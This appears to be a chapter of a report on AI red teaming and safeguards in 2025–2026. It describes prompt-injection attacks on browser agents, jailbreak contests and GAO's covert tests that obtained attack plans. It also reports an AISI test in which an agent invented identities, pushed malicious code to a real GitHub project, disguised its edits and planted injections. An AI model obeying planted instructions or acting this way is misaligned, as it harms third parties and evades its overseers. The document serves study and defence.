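| September 2025 | OpenAI announces plans to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering, and to introduce parental controls |
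| October 2025 | It adds emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for new models |
| February 2026 | It removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| May 2026 | It describes "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time |

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes the September plans. The safety summaries come closest to addressing the underlying problem, since OpenAI acknowledges that warning signs can be spread across many messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. They currently cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they might not catch a chatbot that encouraged someone to gamble away their savings.

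Most of the evidence that these measures work comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, it estimated that unsatisfactory replies in real sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%, and that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations.

An outside test by Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, was less encouraging. It tried ChatGPT for Teens with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to Oregon's complaint, the chatbot offered no resource in 25% of cases, not even a general suggestion of medical help. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about six points either way. The result also depends on how obvious the danger was in each prompt, and Oregon, which is suing OpenAI, has a reason to cite the worst figure it can find. Still, the standard was low, and OpenAI itself says it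 trains its models to direct people to crisis lines. The fixes probably helped a good deal, but in late 2026 they were still unreliable for some of the users who most needed them.

### The cost to privacy

OpenAI produced its figures on suicide and psychosis by analyzing ChatGPT conversations, in which people share things they may not have told anyone else. To find the 0.15% of users who may be planning suicide, the company also has to examine other users' messages.

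How much the company has to examine depends on its purpose. It could estimate a share of 0.15% to within a tenth of its value from a random sample of about 256,000 users, or about one in 2,000 of 500 million, if the detector made no mistakes. It could then keep the totals and delete the rest. Helping someone in danger requires far more, because the system has to check everyone's conversations as they happen and connect what a person writes today with what they wrote last week.

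Protecting children raises the same difficulty. OpenAI (2025) described a system that would predict whether a user is under 18 and automatically move anyone it identified as a minor to a more protected version of ChatGPT. The system has to make this prediction about adults too, and it will move some of them by mistake.

The lawsuits press OpenAI both to limit the data it collects and to keep track of what users write. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and that a proposed class action makes a similar complaint. But a victim's widow, suing over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman. ChatGPT could do that only by keeping track of what he had written.

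Families have also sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Canada in February 2026. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that on November 18 OpenAI told a federal court in California that it shouldn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats. Such a duty would require OpenAI to watch conversations closely enough to recognize a credible threat, and then decide which users to report.

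## Testing that does not stop: agents that browse and act, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode in which ChatGPT opens pages, clicks and types for the user. Its safeguards included a "logged out mode", which keeps the agent out of the user's accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that users were soon sharing prompt injections that worked on Atlas. OpenAI has responded mainly by continuing to attack the agent after release, mostly with automated tools, and fixing the weaknesses it finds.

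### Why an email can give orders

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and any page it opens as one stretch of text. It must distinguish instructions from text that is only there to read, and it sometimes gets this wrong. *SoK*, a survey by Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun (2026), finds that filtering outside material and marking it more clearly both help but aren't yet reliable. The survey advises companies to assume that an agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

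An attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent directly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which someone sends the user an email that tells the agent to forward tax documents. The agent sees these instructions only when the user asks for a summary of unread mail and it opens the email. Calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts and web pages can carry instructions in the same way. Since the agent can do much of what the user can do in a browser, such instructions might also lead it to send money or delete files.

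In one example from OpenAI's automated tests, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

A judge who read only the letter might find nothing wrong with it, because the harm came from sending it. The agent's report to its user can also fail to reveal harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which an injection makes an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

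Testers of agents therefore have to check what the agent did. *GreyZone* (2026), a set of 46 attack scenarios in ten agent applications, uses records of the agent's actions and the state of the application afterwards to determine whether an attack worked. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has written a guide for companies that buy red-teaming services. In it, OWASP says that vendors who test only a model's output miss the most important risks of agents, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026).

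### OpenAI's attack-and-fix cycle

Perez and colleagues had used one language model to attack another in 2022, but they were looking mainly for offensive replies. OpenAI's attacker tries to steer an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps. The company described the cycle in December 2025:

1. The attacker, itself a language model, writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
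2. The simulator plays out what the agent would do and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for injections that work, so it gets better at finding them.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the successful injections, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.
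6. The attacker starts again on the new version.

OpenAI can also feed in techniques that it sees outsiders using. Its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. By December the attacker had found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. One new class of attacks led OpenAI to give all Atlas users a retrained agent.

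The December account gives no success rates from before or after that update, so it is good evidence that the cycle finds failures but not that Atlas became much safer. OpenAI published figures the following July in *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduced a stronger attacker of that name. The company had trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and still finishing the user's task. If the defenders had been rewarded only for resisting, a model could have done well by refusing to open any email.

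| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Scenarios in which testers broke GPT-5.1 with hidden instructions | GPT-Red 84%, people 13% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Success rate above 95% on GPT-5.1, below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-Red's "direct" prompt injections | GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% |
| Several tests of hidden instructions in web pages and developer tools | GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% |

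The 0.05% in the third row is one failure in 2,000, but it covers "direct" injections, which usually means those the attacker addresses to the model itself. Hidden injections are the main danger to a browser agent, and a score just above 97% on them would leave a failure rate of almost 3%, some 60 times as high. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red, so the 0.05% measures resistance to an attacker the model had been trained against.

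GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulated copy, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI said that it had disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards were being tested.

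### What OpenAI doesn't promise

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company can't guarantee that an agent will never follow a planted instruction, so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) called the risks "a feature not a bug". They have a point, because users may well want an agent to follow some instructions in outside material, such as a colleague's emailed request to move a meeting. An agent that ignored every such request would be safe from injections but not much use as an assistant.

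An attack on this scale can succeed even if agents very rarely fail. Suppose an agent follows an injection 0.05% of the time, and the attacker puts it on a page that 10,000 agents read. On average five of them follow it, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9995^10,000, or 99.3%. Someone using a jailbreak has to make each attempt personally and may lose their account, whereas an injection is tried each time someone else's agent reads the page. The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. If they are copies of the same model doing similar tasks, the injection may work on most of them or on none.

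OpenAI leaves some of the protection to users. It recommends using logged-out mode where possible, giving narrow instructions instead of "take whatever action is needed", and carefully checking the confirmation the agent should request before it buys something or sends an email. The advice is sensible, but people who confirm dozens of actions a day will probably stop reading the confirmations. OpenAI's description of the resignation letter doesn't mention a confirmation, so it is unclear whether that step would have stopped the letter.

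### Two public contests

Before Atlas existed, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the public contest that drew 1.8 million attempts to attack agents, from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, without knowing which model they faced. They competed for $171,800 in prizes.

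Each scenario had a rule for the agent and a stated way to break it. In one, a medical assistant must not show a user another patient's records. In another, a shopping agent knows that its customer is 14 and must not buy a gun. AI systems judged the submissions first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

Every model broke every kind of rule more than once. Zou and colleagues report the average success rate per session:

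| Type of violation | Attacks typed into the chat | Instructions hidden in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All, including adopting a forbidden goal | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden instructions worked almost five times as often overall and nearly nine times as often for prohibited actions. The two columns don't cover exactly the same tasks, so the method of attack may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that tested its agent only by typing into the chat would probably have badly underestimated the risk.

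Successful attacks often carried over to other models. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. With only small changes, one template made three of Google's Gemini models break 45% to 58% of the rules, and two models from other companies break 33%.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke 20% to 60% of the rules when given one attack per rule, and most broke nearly all of them when given ten. A typical attacker wouldn't start with such a well-chosen collection, but a patient one could build something similar from published attacks. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

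One common strategy was to insert text that imitated the model's own reasoning. OpenAI, which co-sponsored the contest, later described what sounds like the same trick as a "novel class" of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red. If the two are the same, an attack that researchers had published in July 2025 still worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, a later model.

Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a second Gray Swan contest in March 2026. Contestants could attack only through hidden instructions, and in most scenarios the attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply.

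| | 2025 contest | Contest published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Agents may have made progress even though the rates in the last row are similar. The second contest made success harder by requiring concealment, but it also helped attackers by showing them the whole conversation up to that point and the exact action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess both. The organizers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, so the results may not apply to the products people use.

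Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout, so they evidently weren't running out of ideas. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families. The researchers sent each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all on an open model, and none of these worked on any closed model.

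A fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date, so Gray Swan now repeats the contest. It ran again in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents set up the way companies deploy them.

### A test that attacked outsiders

In both contests the tools were simulated or the agents worked in specially built environments, so a successful attack hurt nobody. In July 2026, AISI tested agents with access to the real internet, and some of them acted against people who had nothing to do with the test.

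AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine measurement of hacking ability. Seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. AISI let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
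|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about one in five runs for Mythos 5, but the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, and planted prompt injections where it reasoned that other AI systems might read them.

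A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

AISI blames several things for the behavior. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. In other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside those limits. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought that models trained to behave well would need that instruction. When it published the report, AISI wasn't yet certain when, or to what extent, Mythos 5 had understood that its actions were real, and the analysis so far had produced mixed results.

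Red teams normally agree in advance on what they may attack, and the maintainers had agreed to nothing. AISI has since changed its procedures:

- Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer controls will limit what agents can reach.
- Monitoring will watch each test as it runs and be able to block actions outside its scope.
- Additional checks will confirm that the agent can solve the task in the intended way.

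iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has also searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed.

From July to October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents acting without authorization during training or testing, and about half affected an outside party. These figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. By his own count, the real number is over 80, though his company has an interest in the subject.

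### Can live monitoring close the gap?

The attack-and-fix cycle can train an agent only against attacks that a person or program has found. Until an attack is found, the agent is exposed to it, and the reasoning trick suggests that the agent may remain exposed for months after researchers publish the attack. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that companies should treat successful attacks as a normal part of running these systems. They want companies to keep detailed records of each system and monitor it for signs of trouble while people are using it, as security teams already do with ordinary computers.

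To detect prompt injection, such a monitor would check outside text whenever it enters the system. It might look for commands in a document that should contain only information, or for a long sentence in a field that should contain only yes or no. It could also flag a web page that changed suddenly, or one that agents read before repeatedly breaking rules.

One objection is that a monitor detects only what its designers thought of. An injection phrased as a polite request from a colleague might show none of these signs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on language models often cause failures that depend on context and are hard to recognize by standard measures. The TechRadar article describes a similar gap in guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. The guidance covers monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but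 leaves out the accounts and access permissions through which an agent acts. So a company could record everything on its own machines and still not notice an agent misusing a customer's login.

The July test supports both sides. AISI had no monitor for fake identities or pressure on maintainers, and the activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. An alarm was finally triggered by data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, it might have continued for longer. But the alarm came from general security monitoring that was not built to watch the test, and it led staff to the malicious code on GitHub. They began to review the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within an hour. A monitor that looks for broad effects, such as unexpected data transfers, can therefore catch behavior that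 nobody foresaw, and it seems a better complement to red teaming than a longer list of suspicious phrases.

Even so, monitoring is often slow. According to the TechRadar article, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and the company took 72 days to detect it.

Another approach is to limit what a deceived agent can do. OWASP recommended this in August 2026 in its list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the advice that companies should design the system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". An injection can't make an agent resign for its user if the agent has no means of sending email, but that agent can't send the out-of-office reply either.

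OWASP ranked prompt injection first, although recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the count could also be low because few criminals attempt them, as seems to have happened with adversarial examples. Unlike an adversarial example, though, an injection can be an ordinary email and needs no mathematics, so it would be risky to count on attackers staying uninterested.

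### OWASP's manual

On October 20, 2026, OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which sets out eight phases for testing models, applications and agents. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when a draft was open for public comment.

| Phase | What testers do, according to the July description |
|---|---|
| Planning | Agree on goals, skills and rules for the test |
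| Reconnaissance | Work out how the system behaves and which model it probably uses |
| Attack surface mapping | Chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system |
| Exploitation | Attack it, for example with prompt injections |
| Persistence | Check whether an attack outlasts the conversation, for instance in the agent's memory |
| Impact assessment | Find out what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread |
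| Reporting | Score the results in a way that others can reproduce |
| Remediation | Fix the weakness and prepare to detect the attack in future |

The fifth and sixth phases matter most for agents. An injection from an email that gets into an agent's memory could affect tasks weeks later. A tester who started each attempt with a clean copy of the agent would never see this effect.

In the last phase of the draft, testers pair every confirmed attack with a way to detect it. The attack then becomes a regression test, which developers rerun whenever they change the software, and a rule for the staff who monitor the live system. Companies that can't train their own attacker can use this process as a smaller version of OpenAI's cycle. This process will catch known attacks that return after an update, but companies still need people or programs to look for new ones.

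OWASP can't make anyone follow the manual, so the manual's influence will depend largely on whether customers ask for it. In its guide for buyers, OWASP already tells them to be suspicious of any vendor that promises complete coverage or one-click testing.

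## Outsiders test released chatbots: the GAO's covert tests of 2026

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan attacks in the United States. Each chatbot refused some requests but produced information for an attack in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on November 18, reports that common techniques were enough to get past the safeguards.

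The companies didn't know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO works for Congress and normally reviews government programs, so private chatbots were an unusual subject. But it had done undercover tests before. In 2007, its staff used a fake company to get a license to buy radioactive material.

Because GAO tested in secret, its investigators faced the same refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans as any other user. A red team working with the developer usually can't test under those conditions, because the developer may exempt the team's accounts from suspension or watch them more closely than a stranger's.

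### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms, then randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios. One was a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage. GAO calls the platforms A to D in its detailed findings without revealing which is which, and it withheld its prompts.

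To check the plans, the investigators did research, visited sites and consulted experts. GAO's Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that a device described by one chatbot would work (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). GAO judged the plans "largely viable", but it changed some checks for safety and didn't test every instruction. It said it was assessing whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

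The plans contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions a date that didn't match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bombing plans contained no hallucinations (invented facts). That seems too generous, because only those plans gave exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. He may have meant only the devices.

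The companies' systems detected some of the testing. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and IBTimes UK reports that GAO couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors. Either way, deleting an answer does little good once the user has read it. A suspension can still stop a user from getting more help later, and it leaves the company with a record it could give to the police.

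### Older models and OpenAI's replay

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. GAO had used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), and by November newer models were available. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed its results applied to a single point in time. But people were using these versions that spring, and if a covert test takes months to check and publish, the products will have changed by the time the results come out.

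OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and judged that three fell short of its policies. As evidence of improvement, it then gave the same requests to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that Astra refused the prompts behind those three responses.

Three refusals are weak evidence. If OpenAI ran each prompt once, a model that still failed on such prompts half the time would refuse all three about one time in eight (0.5³). The replay also used fixed prompts, whereas an investigator who got a refusal would have tried something else, as Anthropic's crowdworkers could in 2022. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and GAO didn't verify it. The replay is a good way to check that old failures are fixed, but OpenAI would have needed a new round of adaptive attacks to show that Astra could withstand GAO's investigators.

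OpenAI's count also shows that a low failure rate can mean little. Three responses out of 325 is less than 1%, but GAO still got what it wanted. In a video interview that GAO produced, Walsh said one company had divided more than 300 prompts roughly into thirds: harmless answers, refusals and redirections to something safer. He replied that the safeguards hadn't worked, because the investigators had obtained the harmful information. The company was probably OpenAI, given the similar number of prompts.

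Some answers may also have been harmless on their own but useful as part of a plan. A judge who scores one response at a time would pass them, just as such a judge could have passed ChatGPT's flattery.

### Too few trials, and no comparison

Anthropic objected that the tests couldn't support comparisons between platforms, and MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed. GAO ran only one test per platform and didn't use the same task for all of them. If one chatbot had held out longer than another, the tests couldn't have shown whether the reason was the chatbot, the scenario or luck.

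All four of GAO's tests succeeded, so an investigation like GAO's probably succeeds about half the time or more. If every such investigation has the same chance p of success, the chance of four successes in a row is p⁴, which is below 5% when p is below about 47%. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats the four tests as a random sample, which they weren't. With a single test, the same reasoning shows only that p is probably above 5%, so the results are weak evidence about any one product.

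A more serious gap is that GAO didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search, so it didn't measure what the companies call "uplift", the extra help that a model gives. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO acknowledged that the details weren't novel and many were available online, but it wrote that plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI. Nobody timed an investigator who had only a search engine, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. GAO told Anthropic that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work.

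OpenAI's experts had made a rough comparison of this kind with GPT-4, but a proper experiment would take a good deal more work. Researchers would randomly give some people a search engine and others a search engine plus a chatbot, and experts would rate the resulting plans without knowing who had used what. Suppose that 30% of the first group and 50% of the second produced a workable plan. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

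(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90.

GAO understandably didn't try this, because the researchers would have had to ask about 180 people to plan an attack and then keep all the plans secure.

The missing comparison doesn't affect GAO's finding about safeguards. The companies forbid this kind of help, and their chatbots refused to give it until the investigators found a way around the refusals. But if people can find the same facts with a web search, stronger safeguards may not make the public much safer. GAO argues that chatbots can also suggest ideas that basic research wouldn't readily turn up, which is plausible but unmeasured.

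### What came from the chatbot?

OpenAI complained that GAO's report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators combined the chatbots' responses with outside sources and their own experience. GAO replied that its description of its methods gave more information, and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

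A real attacker would combine sources too, so the mixture makes the test realistic, but it also makes the result hard to interpret. Readers can't see the conversations, so they can't tell how much of GAO's four plans came from the chatbots and how much from experienced investigators. Together with the missing web search comparison, this is the best reason for caution about the study. The plans show that the safeguards failed, but not how much the failures would help someone who knew less than GAO's staff.

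SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, instead argued that it doesn't moderate all accounts the same way, and that GAO's paid accounts based in the United States carried less risk than free or foreign ones. That is reasonable as a general rule, since paying customers are easier to identify, but someone planning an attack in an American city could well have a paid US account too.

GAO's secrecy about its prompts protects the public but makes the findings harder to use. In its October letter, Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. There is no obvious reason GAO shouldn't privately give a company the conversations that got past its safeguards. Walsh told Cybernews that GAO had debated whether to publish at all and decided that staying quiet would be like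 "putting your head in the sand".

### Who else may test, and on what terms

Unlike most outside testers, GAO is a government agency, so an AI company is unlikely to sue it. It also doesn't depend on keeping an account.

| Tester | Does the company know in advance? | Access | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | No | Ordinary accounts | The findings, but not the prompts or which platform did what |
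| Government testers working with a developer | Yes | Sometimes much deeper than a user's | What the two sides choose to publish |
| Participants in a company's bounty | Yes | Whatever the program covers | Often little, if participants must keep results confidential |
| Independent researchers | Usually not | Ordinary accounts, or a model they can download | What the researchers publish |

Deeper access can make red teaming more useful, because testers who cooperate with a developer can help it find the cause of a failure. CyberScoop describes government red teamers who worked with Anthropic and found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. The company judged the flaw so severe that it restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. GAO's covert tests gave Anthropic much less information about what to repair, but such tests show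 what happens when a stranger attacks the product.

Companies also pay outsiders who find failures through bug bounties, which software makers have used for decades. OpenAI opened one in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000, and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. The original program covered ordinary security flaws and excluded jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI ran separate bounties on biological risks, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its test questions. Participants had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

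Anthropic has published more about its results. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by what it calls constitutional classifiers, which screen requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. In about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the contest, so Anthropic paid about $15 per hour of testing. That May it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in a new, invitation-only program.

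Bounties of this kind are good at finding one type of failure, but the company decides what counts. If a program covers only biological weapons, somebody who discovers that a chatbot gives bad advice to people with epilepsy, or draws gory pictures nobody asked for, can't expect a reward.

### Bans, lawsuits and a safe harbor

Outside a bounty program, a researcher who tries to make a chatbot break its rules usually violates the company's terms of use. The company can close the researcher's account, which may end the research. In the United States, the researcher may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorized access to computers, and about a copyright law against getting around technical protections. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research under the computer fraud law. That policy doesn't stop a company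 from suing, and it's unclear whether the policy covers a test for racial bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that these risks discourage useful research, and they ask companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Several companies had already made legal promises to people looking for security flaws, but some reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

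One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals would pose as them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organizations could vet applicants for protected access, or that companies could review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. Vetting would stop most impostors, but it would also favor people with the right connections. The hobbyists who shared jailbreaks after ChatGPT's release found many weaknesses, and most would have had no university to vouch for them. Appeals are open to more people but come after the suspension, when the researcher has already lost time.

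A legal safe harbor is harder to object to, because a company gives up very little by promising not to sue good-faith researchers. It can still sue criminals. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law. The decision to protect researchers is therefore left largely to the companies.

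### When the report gets an automated reply

Even researchers who have permission to test need someone to read their results. In May 2026, the British security company Mindgard told OpenAI that a small change to a widely shared prompt made ChatGPT produce gruesome and sexualized pictures that the prompt hadn't asked for. One showed a young woman covered in blood, and the researcher who found the problem said some of the images had left him in tears.

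Mindgard says it first got an automated message. Its researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but slight changes got around the block. The BBC reviewed examples made with the GPT-5.4 model and asked OpenAI about them, and OpenAI then added further protections. Mindgard said small changes still produced disturbing material, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake … Images*.

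Although the reply was automated, the attempted block suggests that somebody read the report. Mindgard also sells red teaming and benefits from publicity. But the public explanation and the stronger measures came only after a journalist called, which is discouraging for anyone thinking of reporting a flaw quietly. An earlier GAO brief had described the underlying problem that developers have more incentive to improve a model's performance than to deal with malicious use.

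Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that in July Mindgard found the same technique also worked on Grok. Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, suspected further testing would produce material that would bring the police to the tester's door, which is a real danger where the law makes no exception for testing.

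*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for this kind of breakdown. Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programs that cover more than security flaws and protect people who follow the rules. A shared center would pass reports on to every company that might have the same problem. With such a center, SpaceXAI could have learned about the image prompt in May, along with OpenAI.

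It could also create a new danger, since a collection of working attacks on several companies' models would be worth stealing. The center would have to limit who saw the details. The risk seems manageable, because organizations that coordinate reports about flaws in many vendors' software have limited such access reasonably well for decades.

But the comparison with software has limits. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately and publishes after the vendor has fixed it. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming should be treated as a specialized form of cybersecurity red teaming, but point out that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. This changes the priorities for disclosure and for limiting the damage. For example, OpenAI could block one wording of the image prompt, but the underlying tendency remained,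 and so did other ways to trigger it.

A researcher who waits for a complete fix before publishing may therefore never publish, but releasing the working prompt would let anyone use it. The sensible compromise is probably to keep the prompt private and report early what kind of failure occurred, how often, and in which versions. GAO mostly did this, although it did not report results for each version. Early reporting lets users and companies that build on the model protect themselves without waiting for a fix, for example by checking generated images with a separate filter.

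Sinha and colleagues also want AI red teams to adopt formal rules of engagement, a written agreement between security testers and their clients on what the testers may attack. Such rules suit a hired team better than an independent one like GAO's, which couldn't have negotiated them without telling the companies about the test.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California have written some of these practices into law or official guidance. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

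| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models with "systemic risk", presumed for those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Before or at release | Test the model, normally with independent evaluators, and send the EU's AI Office a report on risks and safeguards | Publish a report that summarizes the assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators |
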